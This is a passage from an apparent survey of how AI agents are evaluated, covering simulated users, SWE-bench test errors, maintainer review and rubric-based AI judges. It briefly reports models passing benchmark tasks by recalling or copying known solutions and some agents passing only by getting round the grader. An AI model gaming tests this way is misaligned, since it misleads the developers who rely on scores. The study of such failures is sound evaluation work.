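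The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which of the seven simulators was used. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the range would be 7.6 points instead of 15.2. The simulator had broken its script in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

The most common violation was giving information too early. Simulated customers are instructed to wait until the agent asks, but one opened a telecoms conversation with a name and phone number. Another said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did, and the agent passed both tasks.

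These results cast some doubt on the "easy mode" explanation. When a simulator gave information early, the agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average, though the effect's direction varied between simulators and subjects. Early disclosure did reduce the agent's work, by about one tool call in successful conversations, but that work was apparently seldom the reason it failed. When the simulator departed from the customer's goal, success was more than 51 points lower, which fits the idea that scores are lower with people partly because people stray from the script. The evidence is indirect, though, since early disclosure may be more common in tasks that are harder for other reasons.

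Following a script is also different from behaving like a person. A real caller may well start with a name and phone number, which would break the rule. A simulator could obey every instruction and still write in long, polite sentences that few customers would type. Jain and Sandhu say they measure obedience to the benchmark's instructions, not realism. The measure is useful because a simulator that invents a result or forgets its goal spoils the task, however human it sounds.

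### Attempts to make simulators more human

Telling a simulator how people behave can make it less like them overall. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

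Seshadri and colleagues tried a simpler instruction to use polite expressions sparingly. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which suggests that five runs per task are too few to measure such changes well.

Another approach is to train a model on real conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that assistants did substantially worse with users simulated by such a model. But a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. The four specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested also lowered the agent's score, to below its score with people, apparently because they were bad at following complicated scripts; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service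 agent.

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, had more success at imitation. They trained small models on nearly 88,000 support chats from a telecoms company. Human judges found the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had only been given instructions, produced the conversations they found least realistic. But a program trained to detect simulated conversations could still tell the best model's from real ones 97.7% of the time. The researchers did not test whether an agent would get the same score with this model as with real customers.

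### What still needs people

Simulators are fast and very cheap. One of the better ones tested by Jain and Sandhu cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, or less than $7 for all 375 tasks. People would need nearly 60 hours to do the same tasks, at the nine or ten minutes per conversation that Seshadri and colleagues allowed. A developer who changes an agent every day can't wait that long. The developer also needs the customer to stay the same, so that a change in score reflects the change to the agent.

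A simulator's errors may affect some agents more than others. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, designs and other projects. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied each simulator seemed, then compared these rankings with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the real one, meaning that about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall reached only 0.44, or about 10 wrong pairs, so the most lifelike simulator is not necessarily the best for comparing agents.

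One reason is that simulated users can be too easily satisfied. In one session, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files and another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere, yet the simulated user called both results "perfect". Checks on simulators can miss such problems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults, including approval of broken work and favouritism towards one agent. The similarity index from the 451-person study detected none of them, though its developers had tried it only on customer service tasks. A new set of measures detected all ten, but the team had developed it in response to these failures.

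Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same. If several simulators agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model's habits, but any claim that an agent works well with people must be tested with people. Seshadri and colleagues add that those people should come from varied backgrounds, since testing with one group could miss problems that another group would have.

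None of these studies compared simulated colleagues with real ones. The closest comparison comes from the sessions on apps and designs, where the simulated users often did the agent's work for it. One simulated user included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did, and once told the agent exactly which function calls to fix. A real colleague might be able to do that too, but has other work and may not reply until the next day. ORGWorld's scripted staff are at least predictable, but an agent that gets answers from them has not shown that it could get the same help from busy people. An employer could check this by having a few employees play the colleagues in some of the tasks.

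## Automated tests compared with human review

Most coding benchmarks use automated tests in place of the reviewer who would decide whether a change goes into the project. These tests produce false passes (bad work accepted) and false fails (good work rejected). Researchers have measured both errors on SWE-bench and its successors and found that neither is rare.

### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

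In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The four maintainers work on three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR uploaded the changes to private copies of the projects and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would, without telling them who had written each change. This was a sensible precaution, because reviewers trust AI-written code less even when it passes the same checks. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents would accept added tests without asking for an explanation if a person wrote them, but only 61.5% would if an AI did.

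Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the code had passed tests. METR also made the review easier on the agents by asking the maintainers not to object to missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 34/68, or 50%.

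Dividing the raw acceptance rate by 68% gives the true share of mergeable work if maintainers accept good changes 68% of the time and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the true share is lower. The 68% baseline comes from 47 changes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% could mean a true share anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

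Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after normalisation, and 34.9 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

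Only some of the gap therefore comes from false passes, in which tests accept a broken fix. Some of it reflects problems such as poor code quality, which the tests were not designed to detect. Minor final objections don't explain the whole gap either. METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

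The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

METR also states that the study does not show a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, as the one who fixed Django's username bug did. An agent might fix verbose code in a minute if told about it, and METR expects that better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. The models tested are also old now. The study mainly shows that a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of an agent's changes are ready to merge.

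Maintainers also make mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. A reviewer can easily spot an awkward function by reading the code, but usually has to run the program to find out how fast it is.

### An earlier study with a harsher result

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, studied the same question on a smaller scale. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which METR had already used in a trial of developers' productivity. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none that the projects could merge without changes.

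| Fault | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in the code that passed the tests as in the code that failed. The test results therefore gave almost no information about the rest of the work, though four pull requests is a very small sample.

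The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a pull request that had passed the automated tests. The original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so about a third of the work remained. The agent could still be useful if reading and understanding its code doesn't take up the time saved.

The rise from none in 2025 to about half in 2026 can't be read as a measure of progress, because the two studies differed. In the earlier one, the reviewers were METR's own staff and counted missing tests as a fault. The human versions of the changes also averaged over 500 lines, according to METR, compared with about 17 in the later study.

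### Writing stricter tests

Adding tests is an obvious response to false passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to all of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed every test so far, and wrote new tests to catch them.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading submissions, all of which had passed the original tests. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found 7.8% of passing patches were wrong and another that found 12.75% of one agent's patches passed despite being wrong.

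One task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, and 25 agent patches passed without the conversion. The new test uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail.

This example also shows how a stricter test can become unfair. A numeric password would crash those 25 versions, and a good reviewer might catch the problem. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the new test arguably checks something nobody asked for.

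Yu and colleagues knew of this risk and read the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, the tests were tied to details of the human fix, so they revised or removed those tests before reporting the figures above. They describe this as a false-fail rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the second share for these tests.

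Some of the repaired tests may still be too strict. Leaving out the 53 tasks with repaired tests lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so about 11% of the tasks account for 23% of the rejections even after the repairs. However, there may just be more ways to get these tasks wrong.

### Correct code that the tests reject

OpenAI, which had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, investigated false fails in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4% of the tasks, they found faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for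 behaviour that the description did not mention.

In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the human fix introduced and the request doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests run. OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks for SWE-bench Verified to remove overly specific tests, but they did not remove this one. In another task, the human pull request fixed three bugs in one mathematical function. The agent receives a report of only one of them, but the tests check all three.

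A model can still pass such a task if it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name in a later version. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for Django's username bug from little more than the task's ID. Unfair tests make this problem worse because they reward an agent for knowing what the human programmer happened to write.

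OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The audit found four main kinds of fault:

- tests that enforce details of the implementation that the request does not give
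- requests that omit something the tests check and the agent could not reasonably infer
- tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete fix passes
- requests that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The remaining 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

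The best model had scored 80.3%, surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. By the lower count, 4.1% of the tasks were broken because their tests were too weak, and an agent can pass those. Another 23.3% had tests that were too strict or requests that were incomplete or misleading. If such tasks were impossible, no model could score above 76.7%. The best model must therefore have passed some of them, by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

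### Regrading the failures

Expert audits are slow, and a failed test doesn't show whether the code or the test was wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for a faster method. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were given the request and the hidden tests for each task. They judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the request but not the tests. Each model rated the task from 1 (fine) to 4 (tests go far beyond the request), and a task counted as overspecified if both gave it at least a 3.

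On 206 tasks where human audits or other evidence had already established whether the task was fair, the two models together flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others.

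That difference alone proves little, since the flagged tasks could simply be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore regraded existing patches from the 30 submissions:

1. They collected 2,186 patches for the flagged tasks that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour and had broken nothing else.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests wherever they demanded a detail that the request left open.
3. The researchers kept a loosened version only if the unfixed code still failed it, and the human fix and the patches that had originally passed still passed it.
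4. They ran the failed patches again.

This time 1,331 of them (61%) passed. If all of those count as correct, each submission gains 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 submissions change rank.

But loosening any test lets more patches pass. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made Claude also loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the 417 failed patches for these tasks, 29% then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and many of the patches had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 1,331 patches probably have the same defect, so Aggarwal and Hu treat their gains as upper bounds.

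The difference between 61% and 29% is still good evidence that the flagged tests are often unfair. In another check, Claude received the same instructions for both groups and could leave the tests unchanged. It changed none of the tests for the 79 unflagged tasks and loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49% of the failed patches passed. This check is not fully independent, because Claude was also one of the two judges that had chosen the groups.

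One task contains both kinds of error. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, kept its data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The request was to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share/`. The original test accepted only the directory for temporary cached files, and all 30 submissions failed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, but it also accepted `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the request supports.

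### How common are false fails?

The published estimates vary a lot, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Invalid tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Flawed tasks among 138 hard ones in SWE-bench Verified | 59.4%, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests reject some reasonable fix | 23% |
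| OpenAI, July 2026 | Broken tasks of any kind in SWE-bench Pro | About 30% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks in SWE-bench Pro whose tests reject some reasonable fix | 35% |

Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for the other 45, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the figure would be 10%. They meant their strict standard to produce an upper limit, but OpenAI's engineers found more faults. The 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit make up 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have no flaws. OpenAI's figure seems more reliable, since six or more engineers looked at each task.

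The 23% figure is higher still because it includes tasks whose tests reject only unusual correct fixes. For example, if a test requires an empty list and nine out of ten developers would naturally return one, the tenth developer's fix fails even though it is correct. Such a task counts as overspecified, but it lowers most agents' scores very little.

METR's maintainers found far fewer false fails. They reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and would have accepted work that the tests rejected in only one task. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 18%. The 1,331 regraded patches make up about 35% of all failures recorded across the 30 submissions. If maintainers rejected half of those for other reasons, as they did with patches that passed the tests, roughly 17% would remain. That is within METR's 18% upper limit, so the two results are less contradictory than they seem.

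### Correcting both errors at once

Stricter tests lower every score, looser tests raise them, and the two corrections also change how the agents rank. The top five submissions in the study by Yu and colleagues also appear in the study by Aggarwal and Hu.

| Submission | Original tests | Stricter tests (Yu and colleagues) | Looser tests (Aggarwal and Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% |
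| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| EPAM with Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% |

Rovo Dev ranks last of the five with the stricter tests and second with the looser ones. EPAM's agent ranks second with the stricter tests and fourth with the looser ones. A benchmark that corrected only one of the errors could therefore produce a ranking no better than the old one.

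The errors partly cancel out in the average score. The 30 leading submissions solved about 74% of the tasks on average. Stricter tests would lower that by about 15 points and looser tests would raise it by about 9, leaving 68%. This figure is rough because both corrections may be too large and some patches that pass the looser tests would fail the stricter ones. It suggests that the original average was not badly wrong, but differences of two or three points between leading agents were too small to mean much.

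### Tasks that nobody solves

Broken tasks become more important as agents improve. Suppose a share *d* of the tasks is broken and impossible to pass, and an agent solves a share *p* of the others. The share of its failures that fall on broken tasks is

*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)).

If *d* is 10%, broken tasks account for 14% of the failures of an agent that solves 30% of the sound tasks, and 53% of the failures of an agent that solves 90% of them. A benchmark with a modest overall error rate can therefore have a very high error rate among the tasks that the best models still fail, which are the tasks developers look at to see what models can't do yet.

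Designers who want a difficult benchmark may keep only the tasks that no model solves, but this also selects for broken tasks. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens, using production records from the third version of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Of the 639 candidate tasks that agents had attempted, there were 125 that no agent passed honestly.

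| What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passes and no other fault is visible | 78 |
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting round the grader | 4 |
| The evidence is too thin to tell | 21 |

In one of the tasks with technical breakdowns, all 18 attempts ended before the agent had done any substantial work. A leaderboard would show 0% for that task, just as it would for a task that was too hard for the agent.

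Lue Chee Lip and colleagues stress that the 78 remaining tasks are only candidates for being truly hard. For 53 of them, the records contain a single run of the reference solution. A working reference solution also doesn't show whether the tests accept other solutions. Every task in SWE-bench Verified has a human fix that passes, yet many of the tasks are unfair. A second solution, written by an engineer who hadn't seen the first, would be much stronger evidence.

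Pass rates alone are not enough to identify broken tasks. Among proposals that the benchmark's reviewers rejected, agents passed 17% of attempts on ambiguous tasks, 18% on broken or unpredictable ones, and 10% on those considered too hard or whose tests fitted only one solution.

### Wrong verdicts on computer use

Automatic graders other than program tests also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

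| Benchmark | Recorded failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 were not the agent's fault (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The causes differed between benchmarks. WebArena compares answers with stored text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench uses the open web, where an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then had to prove it was human to use another. One OSWorld task is to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

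WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in the sample. Its grader looks up specific fields in business records, which leaves less room for different correct answers. But 24 failures are too few to show that the grader is always right.

If 10.7% of an agent's failures were false fails, an agent that scores 60% would be missing about 4 points. The study doesn't show whether agents also receive credit they don't deserve, because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures. The judgements were also difficult. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, they considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong, depending on the judge. Without screenshots, one of the AI judges found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Such errors are hard to find when a benchmark publishes only scores or text logs of its runs.

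### Realistic sources and unsuitable tests

OpenAI attributes the faults in both coding benchmarks to the source of the tasks, which is open-source projects. People wrote the bug reports, code and tests in these projects to work with each other, often through long discussions, and had no reason to make the three match. If a maintainer asks a contributor during the discussion to also fix two related bugs in the same change, the tests will cover three bugs. The agent is given only the original report, which describes one.

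Contributors also write tests for a different purpose, which is to confirm that one particular change works and keeps working. Such a test can reasonably use the name of a new function, because everybody on the project can see it. The test becomes unfair only when a benchmark uses it to judge somebody who has never seen that function. Maintainers had approved every change in SWE-bench Verified, which Brand and Denain found somewhat reassuring. But the maintainers approved each change as a solution to the project's problem, and nobody had asked them whether its tests would be fair to a different solution.

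Tasks taken from real projects can make a worse benchmark than artificial ones. Public projects supply real bugs in real code, which is a large advantage, but presenting a bug without the discussion around it creates a task that no programmer faced in that form.

Designers can repair such tasks in two ways. They can loosen the tests, which risks accepting wrong solutions, or add the missing details to the request, which makes it fairer but even less like the short messages that developers type. Finding the tasks that need repair has become cheap. Aggarwal and Hu spent $94 to have two models judge all the tasks in their study, including all of SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

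OpenAI would prefer new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. *FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is one attempt at this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero.

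The maintainers also had to test their own graders by trying to pass with a lazy or wrong solution and by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference. Where a task allows many solutions, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose, and a program then runs them. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

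In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and asks that the program use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. The maintainer fails it because anyone who later changes where the function sends its warnings would move only the first line.

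Many reviewers would agree with that objection, but some might accept the code or fix it themselves. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously merged, which suggests that whether a fault is serious enough to reject the code depends partly on the reviewer. A second maintainer could grade a sample of the same solutions without seeing the first maintainer's list, and their disagreements would show how much an agent's score depends on one person's taste.

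## Grading work that has no single right answer

A program can test whether a username validator rejects a line break, but not whether a business plan is good. Two consultants may give a client opposite advice and both do good work. Benchmarks of reports, designs, plans and spreadsheets therefore mostly use one of three methods: experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, a panel decides whether a client would accept the agent's work, or an AI judge marks it against a rubric (a list of separate criteria).

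### Comparison with a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses blind comparison. An expert in the relevant occupation reads the request and any files that came with it, then ranks two or more pieces of work without knowing who made them. One is by a professional and the others are by AI models. The expert can rank pieces as tied and writes down the reasons for the ranking. A model's score is either the share of comparisons it wins or the share it wins or ties.

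Each model did the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, each of which took over an hour. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models used many long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### Whether a client would accept it

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to think like a reasonable client. The evaluators read the brief, study the freelancer's finished work and then inspect the agent's. They choose one of three verdicts: the client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equal to the freelancer's, or accept it as better. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides.

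Evaluators use the freelancer's work as the standard, even when it has flaws. If the freelancer left out something minor, evaluators don't penalize the agent for leaving it out too. They can also stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw, which is partly why a judgement took only 11 minutes on average.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project. They gave this up because an agent's work, especially in design, could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

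### A list of criteria

For APEX-Agents, experts wrote one to ten true-or-false criteria per task, about four on average, each describing something the answer must contain. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each criterion separately. It receives the request, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the steps the agent took. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

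Vidgen and colleagues tested the rubrics by having other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. In 10% of those tasks, this exposed a minor problem with the request, the rubric or other task details.

### One brief, three plans

An invented example shows how the methods differ. The owner of a small bakery wants to start delivering bread. She supplies her sales figures and several price quotes, and asks for a plan of no more than two pages. She can spend $3,000 before the launch.

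One agent recommends a courier firm and another a cargo bike, and both plans are plain and sound. A third agent recommends leasing a van, and its plan includes maps, charts and a colour picture of the van. It gives a start-up cost of $2,200 but leaves out $1,900 of insurance listed in the quotes.

| Criterion | Courier | Cargo bike | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one method and a start date | Met | Met | Met |
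| Full start-up cost is no more than $3,000 | Met ($200) | Met ($2,400) | Not met ($4,100) |
| The prices it gives match the quotes | Met | Met | Met |
| Works out correctly how many deliveries a week cover the running costs | Met (20) | Met (24) | Met (30) |
| Fits on two pages | Met | Met | Met |

The courier and bike plans pass under the all-or-nothing rule of APEX-Agents, and the van plan fails. With partial credit, the van plan would get 80%, which is generous given that the owner can't afford it.

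A client panel would probably accept both sound plans. It would reject the van plan if at least two of the three evaluators noticed the missing insurance, but they might miss it in 11 minutes.

Suppose an expert compares each plan blind with the professional's, which also recommends a courier. The courier plan would probably tie. The bike plan could win or lose depending on what the expert thinks of bikes, and the owner might still be able to use it even if it lost. A careful expert would prefer the professional's plan to the van plan, but an expert judging mainly by appearance might choose the van plan.

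The rubric catches the van plan only because somebody thought to write the second criterion. It would miss a fault nobody foresaw. Any baker would object if the bike plan sent the bakery's only assistant out at eight in the morning, when the shop is busiest, but the plan would still meet all five criteria.

### Fixed criteria and an open answer

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of check in a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. It sets the criteria for success before any agent starts, but not the answer. In one task, the agent must recommend one to three studio flats to rent and can choose any that meet the criteria.

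At least three people agreed on the criteria for each task, which number 7.6 on average. They included things that a user would expect without asking. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, needs advice about cold weather. The grading then has three parts:

1. Programs check whatever follows from the answer itself, such as whether the agent added up the monthly cost correctly and kept it under the limit.
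2. An AI model opens the web pages that the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims about rent and availability.
3. An AI judge scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using the results of the first two checks and written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5.

An agent passes a task if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 54.5% of the tasks. That figure depends heavily on the pass mark. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.7% of the tasks at a pass mark of 75% and 11.7% at 95%. The agents' ranking hardly changed between pass marks of 75% and 90%, so the benchmark is better evidence of which agent is ahead than of how often an agent's work is good enough.

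### Agreement beyond chance

An AI judge is useful only if it reaches much the same verdicts as experts would. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which they agree, but this can be high by luck. Two graders who each pass 90% of the work at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a worked example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), graders agree on 90 of 100 items when chance would give 82, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

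Correcting for chance agreement matters for the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The best agent in that paper passed 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would agree on 95.1%. Individual evaluators may have passed more projects than the majority did, so they were not necessarily guessing. But their agreement mostly shows that bad work was easy to recognize. The best agent has since reached 41.3%. At that pass rate, chance agreement would be about 52%, and the same 94.4% would give a kappa of 0.88. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work improves.

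Kappa can also be low for a good judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports values around zero for kinds of misconduct that hardly ever occurred, because a few disagreements about rare cases outweigh agreement on the many other cases.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents gave no agreement figure corrected for chance. He picked the papers partly to illustrate such problems, so the share across the field may be lower.

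### How well AI judges agree with experts

The largest of the recent comparisons concerns investment banking. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two bankers separately mark agents' spreadsheets, slides and documents against 2,464 narrow criteria. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared four AI graders' marks with the final human marks. The table also includes *ShellBench* (2026) on everyday requests, *LexRubric* (2026) on legal work, and *MA-Bench* (2026) on operational planning.

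| What the graders judged | Source | AI judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-have facts in office tasks | Vidgen and colleagues | 98.5%, *κ* = 0.96 | – |
| Narrow criteria for banking files | Dücker and colleagues | 90.8% (best grader) | 92.1%, *κ* = 0.82 |
| Short criteria for everyday requests | *ShellBench* | 89.9%, *κ* = 0.75 | – |
| Whether web pages support claims | Huang and colleagues | *κ* = 0.71 | *κ* = 0.81 |
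| Quality of each part of the work, from 1 to 5 | Huang and colleagues | *κ* = 0.63 | *κ* = 0.64 |
| Legal answers | *LexRubric* | 79.4%, *κ* = 0.59 | – |
| Operational plans | *MA-Bench* | *κ* = 0.34 to 0.54 | *κ* = 0.43 |
| Which piece of work is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | 65.7% | 70.8% |

The 0.96 comes from the published counts, in which the judge and the experts agreed on 736 of 747 marks. The two kappas from EverydayBench count near misses as partial agreement.

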